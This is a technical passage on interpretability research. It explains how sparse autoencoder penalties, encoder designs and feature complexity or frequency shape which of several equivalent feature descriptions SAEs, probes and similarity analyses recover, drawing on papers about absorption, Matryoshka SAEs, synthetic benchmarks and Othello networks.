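An SAE can represent either side of a negation by shifting its offset, as with French and not-French earlier, but a latent for the more common side adds more to the sparsity penalty. If a feature X is true of 5% of inputs and shifts the activation by a vector of length one, a latent for X adds 0.05 to L0 and a latent for "not X" adds 0.95. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values, increases by the same amounts. An SAE will therefore tend to have a latent for whichever side is true less than half of the time.

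At exactly 50% the two sides tie. Under an L1 penalty, many intermediate solutions tie with them. The SAE can place its offset a fraction $c$ of the way from the "not X" activations to the X activations and use two latents, with the value $1-c$ for X and $c$ for "not X". The average cost is

$$0.5\,(1-c) + 0.5\,c = 0.5$$

for every $c$. A penalty on L0 rules out the intermediate solutions, since one of the two latents is then always active and the cost is 1 instead of 0.5, but it still doesn't choose between X and "not X". "Black is to move" is true of about half of all Othello positions. If one SAE has a latent for it and another has a latent for "White is to move", the difference may come from nothing more than the random starting point.

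### A general feature and a specific one

In the earlier example of nested features, latents for G ("in a Romance language") and S ("in French") described the same activations as latents for R ("in a Romance language but not French") and S, except that the direction for S changed from $s$ to $g+s$. Let G be true of 30% of inputs and S of 10%, so that R is true of 20%, and let $g$ and $s$ be orthogonal vectors of length one. Latents for G and R give a third exact description:

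$$h = b + G\,(g+s) + R\,(-s).$$

| Latents | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|
| G and S | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| R and S | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| G and R | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The L0 column is the sum of the two frequencies. L1 also depends on the vectors' lengths. The vector $g+s$ has length $\sqrt2$, and an SAE's directions have length one, so the latent for S in the middle row must have the value 1.41 instead of 1. The L1 for that row is therefore $0.2 + 0.1 \times 1.41 \approx 0.34$.

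Reconstruction is perfect in all three rows, so they differ only in the penalty, and R and S have the lowest penalty under both versions. A ReLU encoder can easily compute R, because a latent with encoder weights $g-s$ has the value 1 on a Spanish sentence and 0 on a French one (ignoring $b$).

*A is for Absorption* calls this effect absorption, because the specific latent takes over the direction of the general one. The paper proves that the penalty falls steadily as a growing share $\delta$ of $g$ moves into the latent for S. Its proof doesn't fix the length of the directions, so for the numbers above it would give a final cost of 0.30 under L1 instead of 0.34. With directions of length one, the cost of a French sentence is

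$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which still falls all the way from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$, so the conclusion holds.

The researchers also trained SAEs on artificial activations with four orthogonal features, one true of 25% of inputs and the others of 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the latent for the common feature no longer fired on inputs with both, as predicted in the table.

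Absorption did not require strict logical implication. In another run, the rare feature appeared without the common one in 5% of its occurrences, and the common feature's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the common feature was alone. Varying the strength of the common feature also made absorption partial, because a single latent for S can't adjust the amounts of $g$ and $s$ separately, so the general latent has to make up the difference. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), toy studies generally agree that ordinary SAEs find the true features in favourable conditions and fail in specific ways when features form a hierarchy.

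### Absorption in language models

*A is for Absorption* looked for absorption in real SAEs using a feature with unambiguous labels, the first letter of a word. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained linear probes to read the letter from the activation at the word. For each letter, they found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

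No SAE matched the probes' F1 scores. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. One latent in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". A latent for "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, but the effect was no longer significant when the part of its direction along the probe was removed first.

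They turned this case into a general measure. First they identified the latents that together represent a letter, adding another latent whenever it raised a classifier's F1 by more than 0.03. This step allows for harmless splits, such as one latent for capital L and another for lower-case l. Next they collected the words on which none of these latents fired, although the probe identified the letter correctly. For each such word, they estimated how much switching off each active latent would change the model's answer. They counted the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeded every other's by at least 1.0 in the model's output scores and its direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe got right.

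Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, with no obvious pattern across layers. Absorption also occurred in TopK SAEs, which have no penalty on latent values but allow only a fixed number of active latents. An SAE that uses one fewer latent for "short" can therefore use another to improve the reconstruction elsewhere.

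The measure probably underestimates absorption. It misses words where several latents share the general direction, and words where the general latent still fires weakly. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has by then moved information about the letter to a later position in the prompt, so switching off latents at the word has little effect.

The probe provides a reference by showing that "starts with S" is linearly readable from the activation for "short" even though the main latent is inactive. Both the network and the SAE retain the information, since anyone who knows that the "short" latent implies an S can combine the two latents with an "or". But the researcher has to find every such exception and cannot tell from the main latent that any exist. The probe also does not show that "starts with S", the label the researchers chose, is a better unit than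 "starts with S, except *short*".

### Latents for combinations

Sparsity can also favour a latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square". *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) argued that this follows from the L1 penalty. Suppose 30% of shapes are blue and 30% are square, independently, so that 9% are both. Two separate latents have an average L0 of 0.60. Three latents for "blue but not square", "square but not blue" and "blue square" reconstruct the same activations with an average L0 of $0.21 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.51$. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are orthogonal and have length one, the L1 penalty falls less, from 0.60 to about 0.55.

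A commenter on Till's post gave weights with which a ReLU encoder can do this. If $x$ is 1 for blue shapes and $y$ is 1 for squares, with 0 otherwise, the three latents are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1),$$

and exactly one of them fires on any shape that is blue or square or both.

Absorption replaces two latents with two others, whereas combining features takes an extra latent. If the SAE has latents to spare, adding the combination always lowers the loss. Otherwise it has to take the extra latent from another feature, perhaps a rare third one. Suppose each active latent adds $\lambda = 0.1$ to the loss, and the third feature has length one and is true of a fraction $q$ of inputs. Leaving it out adds $q$ to the reconstruction error and reduces the penalty by $0.1q$, so the loss rises by $0.9q$. The "blue square" latent reduces the penalty by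 $0.1 \times 0.09 = 0.009$. The combination therefore lowers the total loss if $q$ is below 1%, and the SAE then has no latent for the rare feature. Till was also worried about this outcome, since a researcher would have no sign that anything was missing.

A wider SAE has room for the rare feature, but also for more combinations. If every shape has one of ten colours and one of ten outlines, 20 latents can describe them with an L0 of 2, while 100 latents, one for each combination, can do it with an L0 of 1. The reduction in L0 is less certain if colour and outline vary in strength, because a single latent for "blue square" fixes the ratio between the two strengths. The SAE might then use several latents for the same combination, each with a different ratio.

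Till used this argument to explain a result of Bricken and colleagues, whose smallest SAE had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose. A wider SAE had separate latents for "the" in texts on complex analysis and in texts on topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the network might have very many such fine-grained features. Till thought it more likely that the network has separate features for the word and the subject, and that the SAE combines them. To test this, he proposed penalising SAEs for having similar directions, because combinations that share a component point in similar directions. In a quick trial by a commenter, such a penalty lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, at nearly the same L0, but this doesn't show that the resulting latents are closer to the network's own features.

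Combining latents reduces L0 less in Othello. Suppose a network has directions for "mine" and "yours" on each square and one more for "Black to move". With separate latents, L0 is the number of discs, plus one on Black's turns. The four central squares always hold discs, so splitting the latents for one of them by turn would make the separate turn latent unnecessary and reduce L0 by half a latent on average. Splitting the latents for other squares as well would not reduce it further. Sparsity therefore gives little reason to expect latents such as "black disc with Black to move" for every square.

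### What the encoder can express

The penalty chooses only among the latents that an encoder can compute, and different kinds of SAE have different encoders. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows what three common designs assume. In a ReLU SAE, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. The same is true of JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold. TopK SAEs can separate concepts by angle, but they use the same number of latents for every input, so they suit concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

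To test this, the team made artificial clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 for one that no line could separate. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the SAE's fixed number of active latents exceeded the cluster's dimension.

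Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which compares each activation with learned reference points and activates only the latents for nearby points. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of two-dimensional cluster. It also had the most specific latents for ten classes of photograph in activations from the image model DINOv2, with an F1 of 1 for a few classes.

These designs also treat negation differently. The two sides of a flat boundary have the same shape, so a ReLU latent can represent X or "not X" equally well, and the sparsity penalty determines which one it learns. A SpaDE latent fires only near its reference point, so it can represent a compact cluster, but representing everything outside the cluster would usually take many latents, regardless of how common those inputs are. SpaDE therefore favours the cluster over its negation even before any penalty applies.

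Hindupur and colleagues point out that all the concepts in these experiments were mutually exclusive. The results therefore don't show how the designs compare on nested features like "Romance language" and "French", or on overlapping ones like "blue" and "square". The researchers also warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised, and present SpaDE as an example of design based on the geometry of the data, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

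### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian dolls, change the training objective to make general latents worth keeping. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries at once, each containing all the latents of the smaller ones. Every dictionary has to rebuild the activation by itself. For a set $\mathcal M$ of dictionary sizes, the reconstruction part of the loss is

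$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\Big\lVert h - b_d - \sum_{i\le m} f_i(h)\,d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

The example of G, S and R shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has one latent and the full one has two. If the single latent is G, with the direction $g$, the small dictionary misses $s$ on French sentences, for an average error of 0.1. If it is R, the small dictionary misses $g+s$ on those sentences, which has a squared length of 2, so the error is 0.2. A latent for S with the direction $g+s$ also gives 0.2, because it misses $g$ on the other Romance sentences. The general latent therefore lowers the reconstruction error by 0.1 compared with either alternative, while absorption still lowers L0 by 0.1. If each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, absorption lowers the total loss only when $\lambda$ is greater than 1. With $\lambda$ that large, giving a feature of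 length one its own latent would add more to the loss than it removes.

Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B with five nested dictionaries, ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. They compared it with BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on first letters was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70%, against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

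Matryoshka SAEs also seem to combine features less. The team trained a second SAE on each SAE's directions to rebuild them from a smaller set of shared components. These components explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions, which suggests that the Matryoshka latents have less in common with one another.

The drop in absorption is large and fits the derivation, but the evidence for a broader improvement is weaker. Chanin's later audit found that two of the benchmark scores on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, were unreliable. Matryoshka SAEs also did better than BatchTopK at sparse probing, the score the audit found most reliable. However, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage on the board-game tests of Karvonen and colleagues, and at a high L0 Matryoshka SAEs did slightly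 worse than other designs. This is possibly because a list of pieces on squares contains few general and specific features, so there was little absorption to prevent.

Small dictionaries may also distort the directions of latents. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features, because reconstructing several features imperfectly reduces the error more than reconstructing one perfectly. In the example with a single latent, the direction with the lowest error is halfway between $g$ and $g+s$, at 22.5° to each. Its error is 0.06, compared with 0.10 for $g$. The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE can reduce its error in the same way, so its general latents may fire on the right inputs but have directions that lean towards their most common special cases.

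More recent papers propose other remedies. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to the usual penalty treating each input separately, and adds a term that rewards consistency across inputs. It reports less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to learn the hierarchy explicitly, so that an SAE can have both general and specific latents without merging independent features into latents like "red triangle".

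### When a parent replaces its children

In the cases so far, the competing descriptions carried the same information. A stronger penalty can make it worthwhile to lose some. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this happens for a family of features such as "apple", "banana" and "pear", which share the parent "fruit". Each child has a direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the parent's direction, $r_i$ is specific to the child and $\alpha$ is the strength of the specific part. All these vectors are orthogonal and have length one. If $k$ children are active, the activation is

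$$h = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i\ \text{active}} r_i .$$

With one latent per child, the SAE rebuilds this exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. With a single latent for the parent, it pays only $\lambda$ in penalty but loses all the specific parts, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is at 0.5 for two active children and at 0.33 for four. For a single active child there is no boundary, because the parent latent would save nothing.

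Zhang and colleagues also call this outcome absorption, but it is nearly the reverse of what happened with "short". In that case, specific latents replaced a general latent on some inputs, whereas here the general latent replaces the specific ones, and the SAE can no longer distinguish an apple from a pear. An exact description can also include a parent latent, but it still needs a latent for each specific part. That makes $k+1$ latents, one more than the children alone, so among the exact descriptions sparsity again favours the specific latents. Because "absorption" has these two meanings, Zhang and colleagues' prediction of a lower boundary for Matryoshka SAEs, at $\lambda = \alpha^2$, does not contradict the finding that these SAEs have fewer holes in their general latents.

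In a synthetic test, the predicted boundary was within 15% of the observed one for all 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. But this test compared the losses of the two strategies directly, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Results from trained TopK SAEs are better evidence, and they were close to the prediction in 12 of 16 cases. The other four were all in the largest families, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the specific parts.

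For real SAEs the evidence is more indirect. The team used families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and public SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m. Their preregistered test required a correlation of $-0.6$ or lower between the predicted boundary and a measure of how often a family's members shared the same top latent. The test failed with a correlation of $+0.41$, which they attributed largely to family size. They then developed another measure, the gap between how well the SAE's directions match the parent and how well they match the children, and fixed the method before testing it on new families. Controlling for family size, the correlations with the predicted boundary were $-0.605$ in layer 6 and $-0.914$ in layer 11.

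These correlations are in the predicted direction, and groups of unrelated nouns did not reproduce them. However, the test used family size instead of the number of active children, so among families of the same size, the predicted boundary depends only on $\alpha^2$. The result therefore mainly shows that the parent's direction is less prominent in families whose members differ more from one another, which is a weaker finding than a sharp boundary. An intervention also did not distinguish parents from children. Adding the parent's direction to the activation in layer 6 raised the model's score for the parent category by a median of 0.0523, and adding a child's direction raised it by exactly the same amount.

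## How complexity, strength and frequency affect what is found

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction as well as sparsity, and some features matter far more for reconstruction than others. If a feature is independent of the others, is true of a share $p$ of inputs and shifts the activation by a vector of length $D$, it contributes $p(1-p)D^2$ to the variance of the activations. A feature that is true of 40% of inputs therefore contributes 480 times as much as an equally strong one that is true of 0.05%. Networks also often encode complex features, such as XORs, more weakly than simple ones, even when they have learned both perfectly.

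### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to answer several yes-or-no questions about the same input, each through its own output. In the basic experiment, the input is a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature is the value of one input, $A$. The hard feature is the parity of four others,

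$$P = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2,$$

which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. It is an XOR of four features instead of two. The remaining inputs are noise that the network has to ignore.

The network had four hidden layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. The researchers made the two features statistically independent and each true half the time. They trained the network until both outputs were perfectly accurate on new inputs. Both outputs are linear readouts of the last hidden layer, so a linear probe can recover both features there.

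To measure how strongly the network encoded a feature, the team ran a regression in the opposite direction from a probe, predicting the activation from the feature. For a yes-or-no feature, the prediction $\hat h_f$ is the average activation of the inputs with the same answer. The feature's share of the variance is

$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h - \hat h_f\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

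where $\bar h$ is the average over all inputs.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, a follow-up addressed to neuroscientists, report that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for around 5%. The network mastered the easy feature almost at once, but its share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one. Even the units that carried the most information about the hard feature mostly responded more strongly to the easy one.

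The network still relied on the hard feature despite its small share. The researchers took the difference between the average activations with and without a feature and added or subtracted multiples of it. This reversed the network's answer about that feature on every test input, and only extremely large edits changed its answers about the other feature. Smaller edits were enough for the hard feature because its two groups of activations lie closer together.

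### From parity to interdefinable sets

The easy and hard features have the same role in the network, but they are not logically equivalent, because knowing $A$ gives no information about $P$. The experiment therefore does not directly compare two descriptions of the same facts.

It is still relevant to such comparisons, because the set $W$, $X$, $Y$, $P$ is interdefinable with the simpler set $W$, $X$, $Y$, $Z$. Anyone who knows $W$, $X$ and $Y$ can work out $Z$ from $P$, or $P$ from $Z$. The results suggest that a network that had to output $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $P$ would encode $P$ much more weakly than the rest, although the researchers did not run this exact test. In the earlier formula $h = a\,u + b\,v + \gamma\,ab\,t$, this would mean that $\gamma$ is small even in a network that has to output the product. In Marks's experiment with LLaMA-2-13B, "Alice XOR not" was similarly readable but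 accounted for little of the variation.

Which feature is more complex depends on the network's input. Here the input lists $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ separately, so $P$ takes more work to compute. If the input listed $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $P$, then $Z$ would be the XOR of four inputs. The definitions are as symmetrical as those of "green" and "grue", but the input format breaks the symmetry. An Othello network receives only moves, not colour or ownership, so the formulas alone are not enough to determine whether colour or ownership is harder for it to compute.

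### Why the hard feature is weaker

Networks tend to learn easy features first. In this experiment, a linear probe could decode the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy before any training. To separate the effect of learning order from that of complexity, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. The gap in variance explained narrowed, but the easy feature soon explained more than the hard one and still did at the end of training.

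A further cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which produce different activations. For example, it can compute the XOR of $X$ and $Y$ as "$X$ or $Y$, but not both", or as "$X$ without $Y$, or $Y$ without $X$". The table shows the intermediate results of each method.

| $X$ | $Y$ | $X$ or $Y$ | not both | $X$ without $Y$ | $Y$ without $X$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
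| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intermediate results "$X$ or $Y$" and "not both" are the same for the two middle rows, so they do not show which input was 1. The other pair shows this but is the same for the top and bottom rows. Each pair lacks information that the other contains, so translating either pair into the other must cause some errors. The natural ways of encoding a linear feature, by contrast, are all linear transformations of one another.

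A regression on $P$ alone misses these intermediate results, so the researchers also gave each of the 16 combinations of $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ its own label and measured how much variance all the labels explained together. This regression can capture any function of the four inputs. When the network learned both features at the same time, a large gap between the two features remained. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature was slightly ahead. Learning order and the variety of encodings together seem to account for the gap, at least in these small networks.

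However, the broader measure inflates the result for the hard feature because it counts any trace of the four inputs, including traces that play no part in computing $P$. Before training, the 16 combinations already explained more variance than the easy feature did.

Frequency has a similar effect to complexity. The researchers trained networks on two easy and two hard features. In each pair, one feature was true of half the inputs and the other of 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. The researchers suggest that frequent features get more updates during training, so the network learns them earlier. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because the variance a feature explains depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs for which it is true. This factor is 0.25 for the common features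 and 0.09 for the rare ones. A rare feature would therefore explain only 36% as much variance as a common one even if the network encoded both equally strongly.

Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to read 40 letters and report eight features of them one after another, in an order that varied between datasets. Features reported earlier generally explained more variance just before the output, but order made little difference in the part of the network that reads the input. With English sentences, the identity of a noun explained much more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural, probably because the identity has many possible values and each needs its own output.

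Simple features did not always dominate. Convolutional image networks encoded an object's colour most strongly, as expected, since any pixel of the object reveals it. ResNets, whose layers add their results to their inputs, encoded shape more strongly, although it was the slowest feature to learn. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image, the ResNets switched to favouring colour and texture. In the basic experiment, training with the common algorithm Adam and randomly switching off a moderate share of units gave the hard feature a slight advantage, but only at the very end of training. Researchers therefore have to measure a feature's strength rather than infer it from its complexity.

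### Which methods inherit the difference

The effect of unequal strength on different methods is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose that a network encodes three independent features, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, along orthogonal directions of length one:

$$h = 3a\,u + 2n\,m + x\,t .$$

The network uses the easy feature $a$ and the hard feature $x$ to produce its output, while $n$ is irrelevant to the output.

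| Feature | Share of variance | Distance between two activations that differ only in this feature | Accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 64% | 6 | 100% |
| $n$ | 29% | 4 | 100% |
| $x$ | 7% | 2 | 100% |

Principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variance. A researcher who keeps only the top two components will keep $u$ and $m$ and lose $x$ entirely. Lampinen and colleagues saw this in one of their trained networks. With only the top two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Each easy feature they added to the training task moved the hard feature down by one component.

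Representational similarity analysis, a common way to compare networks with each other or with brains, has the same weakness. The researcher computes the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in one network, does the same in another network, and correlates the two lists of distances. In the example, the squared distance is the sum of 36 if the inputs differ in $a$, 16 if they differ in $n$ and 4 if they differ in $x$. Over random pairs, the squared distances correlate at 0.91 with those of a network that encodes only $a$, but at 0.10 with those of a network that encodes only $x$. The network would appear to encode mainly $a$, although it uses both $a$ and $x$.

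In the experiments too, networks trained on both kinds of feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard features even looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. So with interdefinable features, two Othello networks could look alike because both encode the turn strongly, even if one had directions for colour and the other for ownership.

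A linear probe trained on labels for $x$ can ignore $u$ and $m$ and read $x$ along $t$, however little of the variance $t$ explains. A feature's weakness affects a probe only when there is noise, a shortage of data or a penalty on large weights. If each direction had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a probe for $x$ would be wrong about 2.3% of the time, while a probe for $a$ would almost never be wrong.

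Labels prevent a probe from detecting a stronger feature instead of the intended one only if the training data contain cases where the two features disagree. Suppose that $a$ and $x$ have the same value throughout the training data, and that $n$ is still independent of both. A probe with penalised weights then learns a multiple of $3u + t$, and its score on new data is a multiple of $9a + x$. The sign of this score always matches $a$, so the probe detects $a$ even if the researcher labelled the data for $x$.

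Lampinen and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by training linear and nonlinear classifiers on a finished network's activations to predict a new label that agreed equally often with the easy and the hard feature. They then tested the classifiers on inputs where the two features were unrelated. The classifiers relied on both features about equally if the label had agreed with them weakly during training, but mostly on the easy one if it had agreed strongly. A supervised method can therefore inherit the network's bias toward one feature whenever both features predict its labels.

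For SAEs, the 2024 paper expects a bias towards high-variance features, because the reconstruction error is a sum of squares. The researchers did not train any SAEs to check, but the example shows how the bias would arise. Take a feature of strength $s$, which is 3 for $a$, 2 for $n$ and 1 for $x$, and give it a latent with the value $v$ when the feature is $+1$ and 0 otherwise. With the best offset, the latent and the remaining error together add

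$$\Big(s - \frac{v}{2}\Big)^2 + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

to the loss, which is lowest at $v = 2s - \lambda$. A separate latent is therefore worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is less than $2s$. With $\lambda = 3$, the SAE would have latents for $a$ and $n$ but none for $x$, much like the top two principal components. It might record part of $x$ by splitting the latent for $a$ in two, as with the blue squares earlier, but a researcher looking for a latent that matches $x$ would not find one.

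"Bias" is arguably the wrong word, since the differences in strength reflect real differences in how the network computes each feature. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this view, but they worry about the conclusions that researchers draw. They warn of a "streetlight effect" in which a whole field studies the features that are easy to detect with its methods. Interventions don't fully solve the problem, because researchers usually choose what to edit based on the same analyses.

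### Rare features in artificial data

The sanity checks by Korznikov and colleagues, in which three of the four types of SAE found almost none of the artificial features, also tested the effect of frequency. The researchers let the features' frequencies range from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, instead of making all the features equally common, and kept the rest of the set-up the same.

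All four types now explained 71% of the variance. TopK, which had found nearly everything before, found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most frequent. Matryoshka SAEs found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

Reconstruction hardly suffers from so many omissions because some features occur far more often than others. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of occurrences, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. The features' strengths all come from the same distribution, so a group's share of the variance is about the same as its share of occurrences. A dictionary could therefore omit the rarest 57% of features and lose less than 2% of the variance.

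This does not explain how an SAE reconstructed two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features when every feature was equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that a large set of almost random directions is flexible enough for the encoder to pick out a good combination for each input, though they have not confirmed this. Their results on Gemma-2-2B fit the idea. A JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance after normal training and 58% when the researchers left its directions random and trained only the rest of it.

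The artificial features are unusually crowded, which probably makes them harder to find. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the absolute cosine similarity between a typical direction and its nearest neighbour is about 0.36. The artificial features are also independent of one another, unlike most features of real text.

### Correlated features, hierarchies and variable strength

*SynthSAEBench* is closer to a language model in these respects. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the average similarity to the nearest neighbour is only about 0.15. Frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a child feature can occur only with its more general parent and never with another child of the same parent. There are also weaker random correlations between features. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of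 the features cannot have a latent of their own.

Here too, good reconstruction was a poor guide to whether an SAE had found the features. Of the five types of SAE in the study, Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 scores and matched the true directions best, but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left unexplained, reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on both other measures. When the researchers crowded the same features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the features less well.

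Strengthening the random correlations had a small effect in the same direction. Most SAE types explained more of the variance, and F1 scores fell slightly. The study attributes this to SAEs combining correlated features into one latent, a weaker form of the merging of coextensive features described at the start. The Matryoshka SAEs did not reconstruct better, apparently because more of their latents stopped firing.

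The tests of hierarchy are less informative on this question. The ranking of the SAE types stayed roughly the same with deeper hierarchies, but the researchers did not test the benchmark with the hierarchies removed, so the results do not show how much hierarchy lowers the scores. The benchmark also favors one way of describing the features. Its list of true features includes the equivalents of "Romance language" and "French", but not of "Romance language other than French". If 30% of inputs were in a Romance language and 10% in French, a perfect latent for the other Romance languages would have an F1 of only 0.80 as a detector of "Romance language".

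The effect of frequency is also hard to assess from this benchmark. The researchers lowered all feature frequencies by the same factor and again found much the same ranking, but this does not show whether an SAE finds common features more reliably than rare ones. The F1 score cannot show this either, because it is averaged over latents, so a feature with no latent does not lower it. An SAE with perfect latents for the 4,096 most frequent features would score 1.00 despite missing the other 12,288. Korznikov's team instead looked for the closest latent to each feature, so every missing feature counted against the SAE.

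When each feature's strength varied more from one input to the next, every type of SAE matched the true directions better but had a lower F1. According to the study, the variation makes the directions stand out more, but the weakest occurrences become hard to distinguish from the interference of other features. A researcher who compared two equivalent features, one with a steady strength and one with a variable strength, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which was recovered better, depending on the measure used.

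Neither artificial dataset deliberately includes an XOR of two other features, so the results don't show whether an SAE would find an XOR as readily as its components if the network encoded all three equally strongly. An XOR can be more frequent than its components. If two independent features are each true of 5% of inputs, their XOR is true of 9.5%, so at equal strength it would contribute almost twice as much variance as either of them. A fair test would need to vary the XOR's strength separately from its frequency.

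## Whether the description found is the model's own

In the Othello networks, linear probes recovered ownership but not colour, and edits along the "mine" direction changed the predicted moves. It is tempting to conclude that these networks represent discs as "mine" and "yours", and that "black" and "white" are only human words for them. The argument has three premises:

1. A method recovers one of two equivalent descriptions much better than the other.
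2. The method itself did not favour that description.
3. The model's later layers read that description.

The conclusion is that the model uses this description rather than its equivalent. If the method was biased, that bias may explain the difference in recovery. If no later layer reads the description, it may be a by-product. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because the model might also use the equivalent description in a form the method cannot find.

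### Whether linear readouts are neutral

Linear probes favour features that have directions, and the SAE loss favours descriptions with a low penalty, so neither method is neutral in general. One defence of linear methods is that the network reads its activations linearly. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that attention heads apply a linear map to the information they move, and that the final layer computes its output scores linearly. They prove that any feature read this way lies in a subspace that is the same in every context. The core of the proof is that if a component computes $w \cdot h$, only the part of $h$ along $w$ can affect the result.

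This proves less than it seems, because the paper's definition of such a feature requires it to be linearly decodable. Transformers also contain nonlinear layers, which could compute a disc's colour from its ownership and whose turn it is, even if no direction represented colour.

In one of the paper's experiments, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear final layer. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the transformer happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe then succeeded too. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a feature, unless the network has to read the feature linearly.

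Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models give the same output scores on every input, an invertible matrix and a constant shift turn one model's final-layer activations into the other's. The proof assumes that the activations span all their dimensions and that the output scores depend on every dimension. The matrix and shift preserve everything a linear probe can read. Under these assumptions, colour or ownership must therefore be linearly readable in both models' final layers or in neither.

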